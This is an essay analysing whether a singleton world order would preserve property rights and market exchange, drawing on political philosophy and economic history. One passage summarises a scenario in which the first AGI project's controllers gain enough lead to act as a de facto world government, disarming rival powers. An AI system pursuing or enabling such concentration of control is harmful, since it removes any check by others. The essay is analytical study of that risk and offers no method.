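# Would a singleton world order preserve market exchange and property rights?

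## What a singleton is, and what keeping markets and property would mean

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level, strong enough that nobody can overthrow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency might be an elected parliament, a dictator or a machine. No singleton has ever existed, but Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

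Today's systems of ownership and trade developed in a world of many states. A merchant whose government turns predatory can sometimes move abroad. Under a singleton, there would be no other country to move to and, as Bostrom points out, no competitor to overtake or correct a ruler that fails. Whether people would still own and trade things depends partly on the ruler and partly on what counts as keeping markets and property.

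### The definition and its two powers

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order whose top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation. Whoever sets taxes decides how much of a wage or harvest the earner keeps, and whoever allocates territory decides who holds land. Control over property is therefore part of the concept, and a world body that could stop every war but could not levy a tax or settle a boundary would not be a singleton.

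The definition concerns what the agency is able to do, though, so a singleton could tax lightly and leave every field and workshop with its present owner, as long as it could do otherwise. The ruler is whatever holds decisive control in such an order, whether a person, a committee, an elected assembly or a machine. The subjects are all the people, firms and artificial agents living under it.

A singleton's domain must also include everyone within reach. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to reach it, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. This condition matters to property owners because they could move their savings to an independent colony within reach.

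### Kinds of ruler

Bostrom's examples of a singleton differ in who, if anyone, could decide to take a subject's property. In a world dictatorship, one person could. In a democratic world republic, the subjects or their representatives would have to decide, so the people at risk would mostly be those on the losing side of a vote. A superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would take property or leave it alone depending on its goals. Bostrom also mentions a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world, which for property owners looks much like a dictatorship.

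Bostrom's two remaining kinds of singleton have no governing body. One arises if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures converge on fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. The other is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people obey it and can easily check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it amounts to a singleton. In either case, no ruler could decide to confiscate a farm, but there would also be no office to petition if the code forbade private ownership. Property rights would therefore depend on what the code or the shared values allow.

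According to Bostrom, all these share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that is bad for all of them. An arms race is the usual example. Another of his examples, which draws on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, is close to a problem of property. In it, rivals racing to colonise space burn up resources that belong to nobody. A singleton could settle who gets what before the race began, but the same capacity would let it reassign what people already hold.

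Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does now. A machine ruler might even be almost undetectable, enforcing only certain background conditions, such as security. People under such a ruler could presumably negotiate rent and open restaurants much as they do today. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton must have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to micromanage and to expand their own powers.

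This shows that a singleton and a market economy are compatible, but not that they are likely to go together. Bostrom does not claim that they are, and he says that some possible singletons would have those bureaucratic vices. How likely a singleton is to be restrained depends on how it would come about and what would then constrain its ruler.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as closer to work in progress, gives a recent account of the first of these. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might gain so large a lead that it became a de facto world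 government, able to disarm other powers, automate more than 99% of the economy and take control of resources in space. Forethought calls this speculative, and thinks a private company is less likely than a government to end up in that position, because the company's own government could step in. A ruler that took power this way would already control most of the world's productive capacity, so what its subjects owned would depend more on whether it gave any of that up than on whether it seized their property.

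### Property, contract and exchange

A property right is a recognised claim over a thing. It usually combines the powers to use the thing, keep others from using it, collect the income it yields, and sell it or give it away. A person can hold some of these powers without holding all of them in full. A tenant can use a flat but not sell it, and a landowner may have to let walkers cross a field. A ruler can therefore greatly restrict ownership without abolishing it.

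A contract is an agreement that creates obligations, typically ones that a court or another third party will enforce. Contracts matter most when the two sides fulfil their obligations at different times, such as when a bank lends today and the borrower repays in ten years. Market exchange is the voluntary transfer of goods, labour or assets on terms the parties agree on, normally for money. "Voluntary" means that either side can refuse and go elsewhere.

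Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, explained why any commonwealth needs all of this. No one produces everything he needs, and almost every craft is useful to almost everyone, so people must pass on what they can spare "by exchange, and mutuall contract". Hobbes concluded that the sovereign, the supreme power in a state, must set the rules for how subjects may validly buy, sell, lend and hire. He also wrote that subjects are free to buy and sell because the sovereign has made no law against it. On this view, markets exist by the sovereign's permission, which can be withdrawn.

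### Security against other subjects, and security against the ruler

Suppose a woman owns a shop in a place where the police catch burglars and a court makes a wholesaler repay her when he takes her money and fails to deliver. She has security against other subjects, meaning protection from theft, fraud and breach of contract by private parties. But suppose the ruler can also give her premises to someone else by decree, with no appeal. She then has no protection against expropriation, which is the taking of property by the ruler without compensation, and the police who guard her shop would carry out the decree.

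An order can thus protect property from other subjects without protecting it from the ruler. A singleton would be well placed to protect property from thieves, since no bandit or warlord could resist it. That strength is no reason to expect property to be safe from the singleton itself, and may be a reason to worry that it won't be.

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) draw a similar distinction in *Unbundling Institutions*. They separate "contracting institutions", which govern dealings between ordinary citizens, from "property rights institutions", which protect citizens against the government and powerful elites, mainly because people have different remedies when each fails. Where courts are slow, a lender can charge more interest or lend only to borrowers whose reputations are known. People find such remedies even where enforcement is very expensive. The World Bank figures that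 Acemoglu and Johnson cite put the cost of enforcing a simple debt contract at over 440% of annual income per head in the Dominican Republic, compared with under 12% in New Zealand. But people cannot protect themselves against a predatory ruler in these ways, because contracts depend on political power for their enforcement, so an ordinary contract cannot bind whoever holds that power.

Acemoglu and Johnson compared former European colonies to see whether prosperity depended more on constraining rulers or on enforcing contracts. The colonisers' legal systems had shaped how costly contracts were to enforce, while settler death rates and the size of the local population before colonisation had shaped how far later governments were constrained. This allowed them to estimate the two effects separately. Countries that constrained their rulers had substantially higher incomes, more investment and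 more private credit. After accounting for those constraints, they found that contract enforcement had no detectable effect on any of the three, though there was some sign that it affected the development of stock markets.

That result applies only in part to a singleton, because all the countries in the sample had neighbours and trading partners. The study compares more and less constrained governments in a world of many states, and it has no data on a ruler that faced no outside pressure at all. To the extent that the result does apply, the shopkeeper lacks the protection whose absence does the most economic harm.

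Hobbes accepted the shopkeeper's predicament as the normal condition of property. A subject's ownership of his lands, he wrote, is "a right to exclude all other subjects from the use of them", but it does not exclude the sovereign, whether a monarch or an assembly. He argued that without a commonwealth there is no property, only what each person can take and keep by force, so all ownership begins with the sovereign's distribution. In his example, the English held their land from William the Conqueror. Hobbes thought a sovereign who acted from passion against his own conscience committed a breach of trust, but he denied that this entitled any subject to resist, or even to accuse the sovereign of injustice.

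Locke took the opposite position in the *Second Treatise* (1689). The supreme power, he wrote, "cannot take from any Man any part of his Property without his own consent". People enter society to preserve their property, he argued, and it would be absurd to suppose that they lose it by entering. Locke's "cannot" is a claim about right, so it gives a standard for judging a seizure but does not prevent one. A singleton could take property without any right to it, because by definition it is strong enough to defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

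### Four possible outcomes

Markets and property would survive most completely if ownership were secure against everyone, including the ruler. Because a singleton can by definition control taxation and the allocation of territory, this security has to come from within the ruler rather than from its weakness. Control could be divided so that no one faction can order a seizure, or the ruler's goals could make it reliably unwilling to order one. Either would make a promise to respect property what economists call a credible commitment, which others can rely on because the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break it later. Ordinary taxes are compatible with this outcome if owners can foresee them and the ruler keeps to its announced rules.

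Alternatively, subjects might hold property at the ruler's pleasure, as in Hobbes's account. Shops open, banks lend and courts settle disputes between neighbours, but the ruler can take any of it whenever it likes. This may look just like secure ownership for decades, because a ruler that can seize a factory need not ever do so. The difference would affect what people expect, and so whether anyone plants an orchard that takes fifteen years to pay for itself.

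A ruler could also own everything and still use prices. A shadow price is the gain in a plan's value from one more unit of a scarce input, and it can be calculated without any sale. If a plan for building tractors is short of steel, and one more tonne would allow two more tractors, the shadow price of a tonne is two tractors. The ruler could charge its departments such prices to keep them from wasting steel, much as a large company bills one division for another's services. It could also make the departments compete. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent ruler might use evolutionary algorithms (methods that generate many variants and keep the successful ones) to increase diversity within its domain, where that served its goals. But the departments would have no property rights, since they would not own the steel, keep the proceeds or be able to refuse to take part.

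Finally, there might be no exchange at all. The ruler could ration goods and assign tasks directly. Or its machines could produce everything it wanted, while its subjects, if any remained, had nothing it needed and owned nothing they could trade with one another.

A real singleton could mix these arrangements. It might keep all land for itself and leave clothes and furniture to their owners. It might also allow different rules in different regions, as Bostrom suggests a good singleton would do to reduce the danger of one bad system everywhere. The claim that a singleton would "keep markets" can mean different things, depending on which of the four arrangements the speaker has in mind. Two of them would have busy shops and fit the description, but only one of those two would protect shopkeepers from a decree.

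### Lock-in

How long an outcome lasts is a separate matter. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls this the best available definition, but concedes that no sharp line divides lock-in from milder ways in which the past constrains the future. A locked-in feature may be very hard to change, but it need not be. In some of the central cases, the people in power could change their society at any time but never will.

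A singleton can be permanent without locking in any rules about property. A world republic, for example, might be impossible to overthrow and still rewrite its inheritance law after every election. Owners who rely on the government's permanence to protect their property rights may therefore be disappointed.

Which of the four outcomes a singleton would produce, and for how long, depends on the answers to these questions:

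- Will people trade, keep contracts and save when the only power that can enforce their agreements can also take what they own?
- Does a ruler without rivals do better for itself by taxing property year after year than by seizing it?
- Could a single planner run an economy well without the prices that buyers and sellers generate?
- How did past rulers who faced no strong rivals treat merchants and owners?
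- What reason to respect property remains once the ruler no longer needs other people's work?
- Is property safer when several parties share control of the singleton?
- Could anyone make a market order permanent, and would it be right to do so?

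## Trade, contracts and saving under a single enforcer

Suppose a grain dealer delivers wheat to a miller in March, and the miller promises to pay £110 in October, once he has sold the flour. By October the wheat is gone, and if nobody can make the miller pay, he is £110 better off keeping the money. The dealer foresees this in March and keeps his wheat, so a trade that would have benefited both men never happens. The same problem can arise with loans, wages, insurance and orders for machinery, because one side performs before the other.

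### Contracts between subjects

Hobbes argued that when no common power stands over both parties to a contract, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to void the agreement. Inside a commonwealth, the one who performs first knows that somebody can compel the other to perform.

Enforcement doesn't have to be certain. Suppose a court makes a defaulting miller pay the £110 he owes plus a £50 penalty with probability p. Defaulting then costs him £160 × p on average, while paying costs him £110, so he pays whenever p is above about 69%. The dealer can work this out too, so he delivers the wheat, and the deal may go through without either of them going to court.

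An all-powerful ruler could carry out any judgment, but that alone does not make it likely that a broken agreement will be enforced. A court also has to find out who broke it, and the ruler might appoint judges who are slow or take bribes. A singleton's clearest advantage is its reach. Today a debtor can move himself and his money abroad, and a creditor who wins in one country may have to start again in another. Under a single enforcer, moving would not put the debtor or his money out of the court's reach.

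### What one jurisdiction could add to trade

Economists have tried to measure how much trade national borders prevent, most famously between Canada and the United States. They use a gravity equation, which predicts the trade between two places from the size of their economies and the distance between them. John McCallum (1995) found that in 1988 Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with American states of similar size and distance. *Do National Borders Matter for Quebec's Trade?*, which used revised data for 1988 to 1990, again put the multiple above 20, and higher still for Quebec. If a border between two friendly neighbours reduced trade that much, merging the world's jurisdictions could increase trade many times over.

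Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. McCallum's equation left out how hard it is for each place to trade with everyone else. Most of Ontario's potential customers live outside Canada, so a border that makes them harder to reach pushes Ontario to sell more to Quebec. The border therefore increases trade among the provinces as well as reducing trade across it, and McCallum's figure is a ratio of the two. The increase is large because Canada's economy is small. Anderson and van Wincoop estimate that borders multiply trade among provinces about sixfold but raise trade among American states by only a quarter. For 1993, McCallum's method gives a ratio of 16.4, and the corrected ratio is 10.7.

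Anderson and van Wincoop also calculated how much trade would flow if all border barriers disappeared and distances stayed the same, which even the corrected ratio does not measure. They found that borders reduce trade between the United States and Canada by 44%, and trade among other industrialised countries by 29%. Removing the barriers would therefore raise that trade by roughly 79% and 41% respectively. Some of the increase would replace domestic trade, so total trade would grow by less. Statistics Canada's *Analytical Studies* notes that estimates of the Canadian border's effect have fallen since McCallum, as researchers improved their theory, data and methods.

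A singleton might capture only part of this gain. The barriers include the costs of learning about foreign customers and redesigning products for them, along with legal and regulatory costs, and one legal system would mostly reduce the legal ones. A singleton could also keep regional tariffs and licensing rules. On the other hand, the estimates cover rich countries whose courts mostly work. The gain might be larger where foreign creditors now have little hope of a fair hearing, but that is a guess these studies don't test.

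### Losing the second court and the second currency

A Brazilian exporter and a Japanese buyer can agree today that arbitrators in London will settle their disputes under English law. If English law became unpredictable, merchants could name Singapore instead. This choice protects them and lets everyone compare legal systems. A singleton could still let its subjects choose among courts, particularly if it allowed different rules in different regions. But each court would operate by the singleton's permission, and none could enforce a judgment against it.

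A single world currency would spare traders the cost of exchanging currencies and lenders the risk of exchange rates changing during a loan. But savers who distrust their own government's money can now hold dollars or euros, and a single currency would remove that option. If its issuer printed enough money to double all prices, their cash would lose half its value without the ruler having to issue a decree against anyone's property. They could buy land or gold as a precaution, but the same ruler could seize those too.

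### Trading on reputation

People also keep agreements that no court would enforce, because they want others to deal with them again. Avner Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) examines the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily lie about the price. Greif concluded from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and passed on news of who had cheated. They refused to employ a cheat until he had compensated his victim, so an agent who robbed one member risked losing the business of all of them.

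Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) re-examined the letters in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* and found little sign of a closed coalition or of collective punishment. They argued that the traders used reputation alongside the courts, much as other merchants did. Greif replied that Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on unrepresentative examples, and that courts played only a marginal part in disputes between merchants and their agents.

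Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce agreements, but they disagree about whether it could have done so without courts behind it. The letters are therefore decent evidence that a singleton's subjects could make deals its courts didn't enforce, but much weaker evidence that they could trade without any courts. Reputation also depends on traders being free to refuse business and to gossip about one another, and a ruler could take away either freedom. It works best among people who expect to meet again, so it is poorly suited to financing a railway with the savings of thousands of strangers.

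### When the ruler makes the promise

When a ruler is a party to a deal, Hobbes's reasoning gives the other party grounds for distrust. No higher power can force the ruler to perform, so anyone who performs first has no assurance that the ruler will.

The standard example is a capital levy, a one-off tax on existing wealth. Suppose a mill costs £100 to build and earns £12 a year, and the ruler promises to take only a quarter of the earnings. The owner expects to keep £9 a year, decides that is enough, and builds the mill. Once it stands, the ruler can take all £12, or the mill itself. The mill works whoever owns it, so seizing it doesn't undo the investment already made. The promise may have been sincere, but keeping it stops being the ruler's best choice once the owner has acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency.

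Subjects who foresee seizure don't build mills, so the ruler collects nothing instead of £3 a year. It would do better if it could make a credible commitment by giving up the power to seize. Promising to impose the levy only once does not help, because next year's mills will be just as exposed to seizure as this year's.

A ruler that expects to stay in power can lose future revenue by seizing property. Suppose there are 100 mills that last for ever and run equally well in anyone's hands. Seizing them brings the ruler an extra £9 a year from each, but nobody builds another, so it loses the £3 a year it would have collected from every future mill. If the ruler discounts future income at 3% a year, leaving the mills alone is more profitable only if subjects would then build more than 9 new ones a year. At a discount rate of 10%, they would have to build more than 30. Seizure may therefore be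 more profitable for a ruler that is impatient or whose economy has stopped growing.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe something close to this in medieval and early modern Europe. Kings often repaid their loans because they wanted to borrow again. But when a war threatened a king's survival, he valued immediate cash much more than future loans, and he defaulted. Kings also broke their commitments when they found another source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances.

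A singleton would have no foreign wars to pay for, so the emergency that most often drove kings to default would disappear. Civil unrest, natural disasters or impatience could still lead it to default.

### Boycotts, and where they stop working

Subjects can also discipline a ruler by acting together. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, studied medieval rulers whose towns depended on visiting merchants. A ruler could rob one merchant and lose little if only that merchant stayed away, especially when trade was already plentiful. To be deterred, the ruler had to expect that many merchants would stop trading if one was robbed.

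Such a boycott is hard to sustain. While most merchants stay away, the few who still come can charge high prices, and the ruler can offer them special privileges. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds solved this problem by punishing members who broke the boycott. When the Hanse, a league of mostly German trading towns, embargoed Flanders in 1358, it threatened to permanently expel any member that kept trading there. Bruges tried to tempt individual towns with privileges, and Cologne refused. Flanders came to terms in 1360.

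The subjects of a singleton could not take their goods elsewhere, as the Hanse's merchants could, and there would be no rival ruler to welcome them or lend them ships. They could still withhold new investment by planting wheat instead of an orchard, or by spending what they would have saved. That would hurt a ruler that needed their output, and a wish for future revenue might restrain it even without an organised boycott. But a boycott needs an organisation that the ruler tolerates. A medieval prince could not dissolve the Hanse, because most of its members lived beyond his borders, whereas every guild under a singleton would be within the ruler's reach.

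By definition, a singleton would also escape the last check on a king, the risk that his subjects would depose him. Only something inside the government could bind the ruler, such as a bargain that its members struck before anyone had control, or a charter that machines enforce.

### The saver's sum

A little arithmetic shows how much such doubts cost. The expropriation hazard, h, is the yearly probability that an owner loses an asset to expropriation. Let d be the return a saver would want on a perfectly safe asset, and r the return she requires on one the ruler might take. She keeps the asset and its return with probability 1 − h and otherwise gets nothing, so she breaks even when

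(1 + r)(1 − h) = 1 + d

With d at 3% and h at 10%, r is about 14.4%. An investment that would earn 8% a year if the ruler left it alone would be worth making in a safe country, but nobody makes it here. The effect grows with time because the owner has to escape seizure every year. The table shows the return the owner needs, her chance of still owning the asset later, and the payout that would justify spending £100 on an orchard that yields its whole return in year fifteen.

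| Yearly hazard | Required return | Chance of keeping it 15 years | Chance of keeping it 30 years | Orchard payout needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | £156 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 86% | 74% | £181 |
| 5% | 8.4% | 46% | 21% | £336 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 21% | 4% | £757 |

People facing a high risk of confiscation might still save, but they would favour assets that pay off quickly or are easy to hide, such as a season's stock of cloth or a bag of coins under the floor. Such an economy can have active markets but very few long-term investments such as orchards.

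By the same calculation, better policing makes saving more attractive only if the ruler's takings rise by less than theft falls. Suppose thieves take 4% of assets a year and the ruler takes 1%. A singleton that ended theft but raised its own takings to 5% would leave the required return at about 8.4%, almost unchanged.

The formula assumes that the saver knows the hazard, that it stays constant, and that she cares only about her average return. Someone who fears ruin would demand more than 14.4%. Today she can spread her savings across countries. If she splits them between two countries whose governments each have an independent 10% chance of seizing her assets in a given year, she has only a 1% chance of losing everything that year. A single ruler could seize all her savings with one decree, wherever she kept them.

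### England after 1688

North and Weingast describe the best-known case of a ruler who came to accept limits. In the early seventeenth century, England's Stuart kings demanded loans that lenders could not safely refuse. James I borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to repay the principal and insisted on renewing the loan. The lenders received no interest for the next several years, and the Crown cut the rate to 8% without their agreement. They got their money back in 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which bankrupted many of them.

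The Stuarts also sold monopolies over existing trades. North and Weingast point out that a monopoly grant could do more harm than a 100% tax on profits, because people already in the trade lost the value of what they had invested as well as their future earnings. Courts sometimes ruled against the Crown, but the king could dismiss judges, and his own court, the Star Chamber, could overrule them. The king's wish to borrow again evidently did not stop any of this.

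Parliament changed the arrangement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which it replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the king needed its consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. Parliament set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 it had the government's lenders form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once, and the king would have been cut off from further credit.

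Lenders responded by lending more than the reformers had expected. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2 to 3% of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40%). The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that when a borrower takes far more money and the interest rate still falls, lenders must think the risk has dropped.

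The saver's sum gives a rough estimate of the change. If the safe return was about 4%, the rate at which Holland was borrowing around 1688, then a rate of 14% corresponds to a yearly hazard of nearly 9%, and a rate of 8% to just under 4%. These numbers are weak evidence, since interest rates also depend on wars, on how easily a lender can resell a loan and, in England's case, on whether the Stuarts might return.

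Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the story on this ground. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier working paper with the same title as North and Weingast's, they reported that the extra interest Britain paid as a risky borrower rose in the decades after the Revolution. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

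Evidence from private borrowing does not support the original account either. In *Financial Developments in London*, Sussman found that London's interest rates had been falling alongside Amsterdam's well before 1688, and that the two diverged after the Revolution until the 1730s. He also cites Gregory Clark (1996), who found that the Revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital, although owners should have accepted lower returns if they had suddenly felt safer.

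Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the Revolution's importance but narrows the claim. He argues that the Stuarts' main failing was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights; distrust over private property mattered less. To remedy this, Parliament granted taxes for short periods. William III received the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, and later for a few years at a time, whereas James II had held most of his revenue for life. Cox calculated that Parliament could threaten to cut off income worth 7% of James's yearly revenue and 69% of William's, after giving less weight to threats further in the future. Parliament then became much more willing to grant taxes, and by 1700 receipts had tripled from their average of £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685.

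Sussman and Yafeh's evidence is strong evidence against the idea that a constitution quickly makes savers feel safe. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Parliament's control changed how the government raised money, since borrowing and tax receipts both jumped soon after the Revolution. A government borrowing heavily in wartime would also be expected to pay high interest rates. A cautious reading is that the reforms let the state borrow and tax far more within a decade, but lenders took a generation or more to treat it as a safe borrower.

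A singleton would find the English remedy hard to copy. Parliament could withhold money from William because he needed it to fight France, but a ruler with no wars to fight may not need anyone to grant it money. The settlement also rested on a threat, since opponents of the Crown had already removed two kings. North and Weingast think the first uprising would probably have failed if Charles I had possessed a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. A singleton has the equivalent of that army by definition. English lenders hesitated for decades even with Parliament's protection, so a singleton's subjects might hesitate for longer.

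### Separating the two kinds of security

England's courts, taxes and wars all changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate using one country's history. As the previous section described, Acemoglu and Johnson used the history of European colonies to estimate the effects of courts and of limits on rulers separately. They scored courts by how many formalities it took to collect on a bounced cheque worth 5% of average yearly income. For limits on rulers, they used an index from one to seven of how far formal rules constrained the executive. The method works only if each historical cause affects one of the two and not the other, and with these measures that condition held. Once they accounted for death rates among early European settlers, former British colonies had no tighter limits on the executive than former French ones, and settler deaths did not predict how formal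 the courts were.

Surveys of businesses provided a check that the two measures captured different things. The colonisers' legal system predicted where firms complained about the quality of courts, while settler deaths and early population density predicted where they complained about corruption and unpredictable government.

In the main estimate, which covers 51 countries, one more point on the executive index multiplies income per head by about 2.7. The estimate is imprecise, with the usual 95% range running from about 1.5 to almost 5. It is also far larger than the simple correlation in the same data, which implies an increase of about 36% per point. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute gaps of this kind to crude measurement of institutions, which weakens simple correlations. Another possibility is that places where settlers survived also gained the settlers' schooling and skills, which would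 explain part of the estimated benefit of restraining rulers.

The finding that courts made no detectable difference to income is also uncertain. The central estimate is close to zero, but the 95% range includes a fall in income of about a third for each extra point of legal formality, so the study cannot rule out a large loss. When Acemoglu and Johnson switched to other measures of security against the ruler, greater legal formality even appeared to go with higher incomes. British colonial law is linked to better scores on those measures, so using them makes it harder to separate the effect of courts from the effect of security against the ruler.

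Better courts were associated with larger stock markets. People who buy shares give money to strangers and rely on the law to protect them, while banks can monitor their borrowers and refuse to lend to them again. Limits on the executive mattered for investment of every kind, and one more point on the index raised it by almost 5% of national income. If these patterns carried over to a singleton, excellent courts might encourage people to buy shares in distant companies without increasing their total investment.

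Durlauf (2018), in *Institutions, Development and Growth*, notes that studies differ widely in what they mean by "institutions" and in how they think institutions affect development. Acemoglu and Johnson's index, for instance, tracks limits on the executive and would miss a legislature that seized owners' property. Their results don't contradict Hobbes, either, because every country in the sample had some court where a creditor could try to collect a debt. The study therefore compares clumsy enforcement with good enforcement, whereas the grain dealer in March had no enforcement at all.

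## Why a ruler without rivals might tax property and not seize it

Even a ruler that nobody can constrain might leave most property alone, because it would collect more by taxing owners every year than by robbing them once. The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). It could apply to a singleton because it doesn't rely on courts, charters or parliaments. But it assumes that the ruler wants revenue, expects to be around to collect it, and needs its subjects to produce it.

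### Bandits who settle down

Olson began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated the large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits, which was odd because Feng took their money continuously, while roving bandits soon moved on.

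Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. If he takes only a regular share, his victims know they will keep the rest, so they have a reason to plant, save and build. His share of this larger output is worth more than everything he could have plundered. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) formalizes the argument.

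Olson called a ruler's stake in total output its "encompassing interest". The larger the share of any extra income the ruler collects, the more it gains when its subjects prosper. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought the image of the state as a wolf hunting elk was misleading. The comparison also implies that the protection is conditional, since a rancher looks after his cattle only while they are worth more to him alive than dead.

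McGuire returned to the model in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) and specified that its king holds power indefinitely and spends nothing to keep it. Real kings had to pay for armies and still lost their thrones. A singleton comes closer to this assumption, although it might still have to spend something to stay supreme.

### The tax rate that suits the ruler

A small example shows why a selfish ruler stops short of taking everything. Suppose output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. With no tax, people produce 100 units. Each percentage point of tax costs one unit, because working and investing become less worthwhile. The ruler's revenue is then

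t × 100(1 − t)

A 20% tax leaves output at 80 and raises 16. An 80% tax also raises 16, because output falls to 20. Revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, where output is 50 and the ruler collects 25. A ruler that cares only about revenue stops there, since a higher rate would shrink output enough to reduce revenue.

This restraint is modest. Of a possible 100 units, the subjects keep 25, the ruler takes 25, and nobody produces the other 50. Olson recalled a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and so looks after it, as a house owner fixes faulty wiring. Olson agreed that an absolute ruler has this incentive. But such a ruler in effect owns all the country's wealth, including people's capacity to work, and has the same reason as any monopolist to charge as much as possible for it.

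Rulers may treat taxpayers better if they earn their own living in the same economy. Suppose the ruling group also earns a share F of all market income and pays the same tax as everyone else. Its total income is tax revenue plus what it keeps of its own earnings:

100(1 − t) × [t + F(1 − t)]

This is largest when

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

for any F up to one half. Beyond that, the group does best with no tax at all, apart from whatever it needs for public goods, which are things such as roads and policing that benefit people whether or not they pay.

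| Ruling group's share of market income | Best tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Ruling group's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 44% | 56 | 25 | 28 |
| 25% | 33% | 67 | 22 | 33 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 | 14 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In every row the ruling group ends up with half of total output, but a group with a larger stake in the market chooses a lower tax rate, which leaves more output to divide.

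### A dictator and a world republic

A world dictator who lives entirely off taxes belongs in the top row, while a world republic could belong in any row. A governing majority that earned at least half of the world's market income would have no reason to tax the minority for its own benefit. McGuire finds the same tendency in a more general model, in which governments whose supporters own enough of the economy tax only to pay for public investment.

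But F measures income, and a majority of voters can earn a small share of it. If the poorer half of the world's people formed the government and earned 10% of market income, their best tax rate would be 44%, not far below the dictator's. The resulting distribution might be fairer, but owners of farms and factories would have little reason to feel safer than under a dictator. Olson also warned that democracies often serve groups much narrower than a majority. He estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. Such a group gains from a transfer to itself unless the transfer costs society at least a hundred times what the group wins.

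The result also depends on everyone paying the same rate. If the ruling group could exempt itself and tax only outsiders, its own earnings would give it no reason to keep the rate low, and in the example it would set the outsiders' rate at 50% however large its own share was. A rule requiring equal tax rates would protect minorities in a world republic, provided the majority couldn't repeal it.

Rulers can also get a large share of market income by seizing the businesses that earn it. The model takes that share, F, as given and derives only the resulting tax rate, so a low tax rate does not prove that the ruler has respected property.

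### What the ruler spends money on

A self-interested ruler also has a reason to pay for public goods, because it takes a share of whatever they add to output. But it stops spending while another pound would still add more than a pound to output. Olson calculated that a ruler that takes a third of any extra income will spend until another pound raises national income by only three pounds. At the 50% tax rate in the example, it will spend until another pound raises output by only two.

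Suppose an irrigation scheme costs £10 million and the ruler collects half of any added output in tax. If the scheme would add £15 million to output, the country would gain from it, but the ruler would collect only £7.5 million and so would not build it. If it would add £25 million, the ruler would collect £12.5 million and build it. The same reasoning applies to courts and police. A ruler interested only in revenue would suppress theft and enforce contracts between its subjects, since both raise taxable income, but it would neglect some improvements that would benefit the country by more than they cost.

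McGuire's model allows an exception, in which a selfish autocrat provides more public capital than a benevolent government would. Heavy taxes reduce what each pound of public investment produces, which discourages a ruler from investing. But they may also shrink the tax base so much that the ruler invests more to win some of it back. A world dictator could therefore build excellent roads without its subjects being any better protected from it.

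### How long the ruler expects to last

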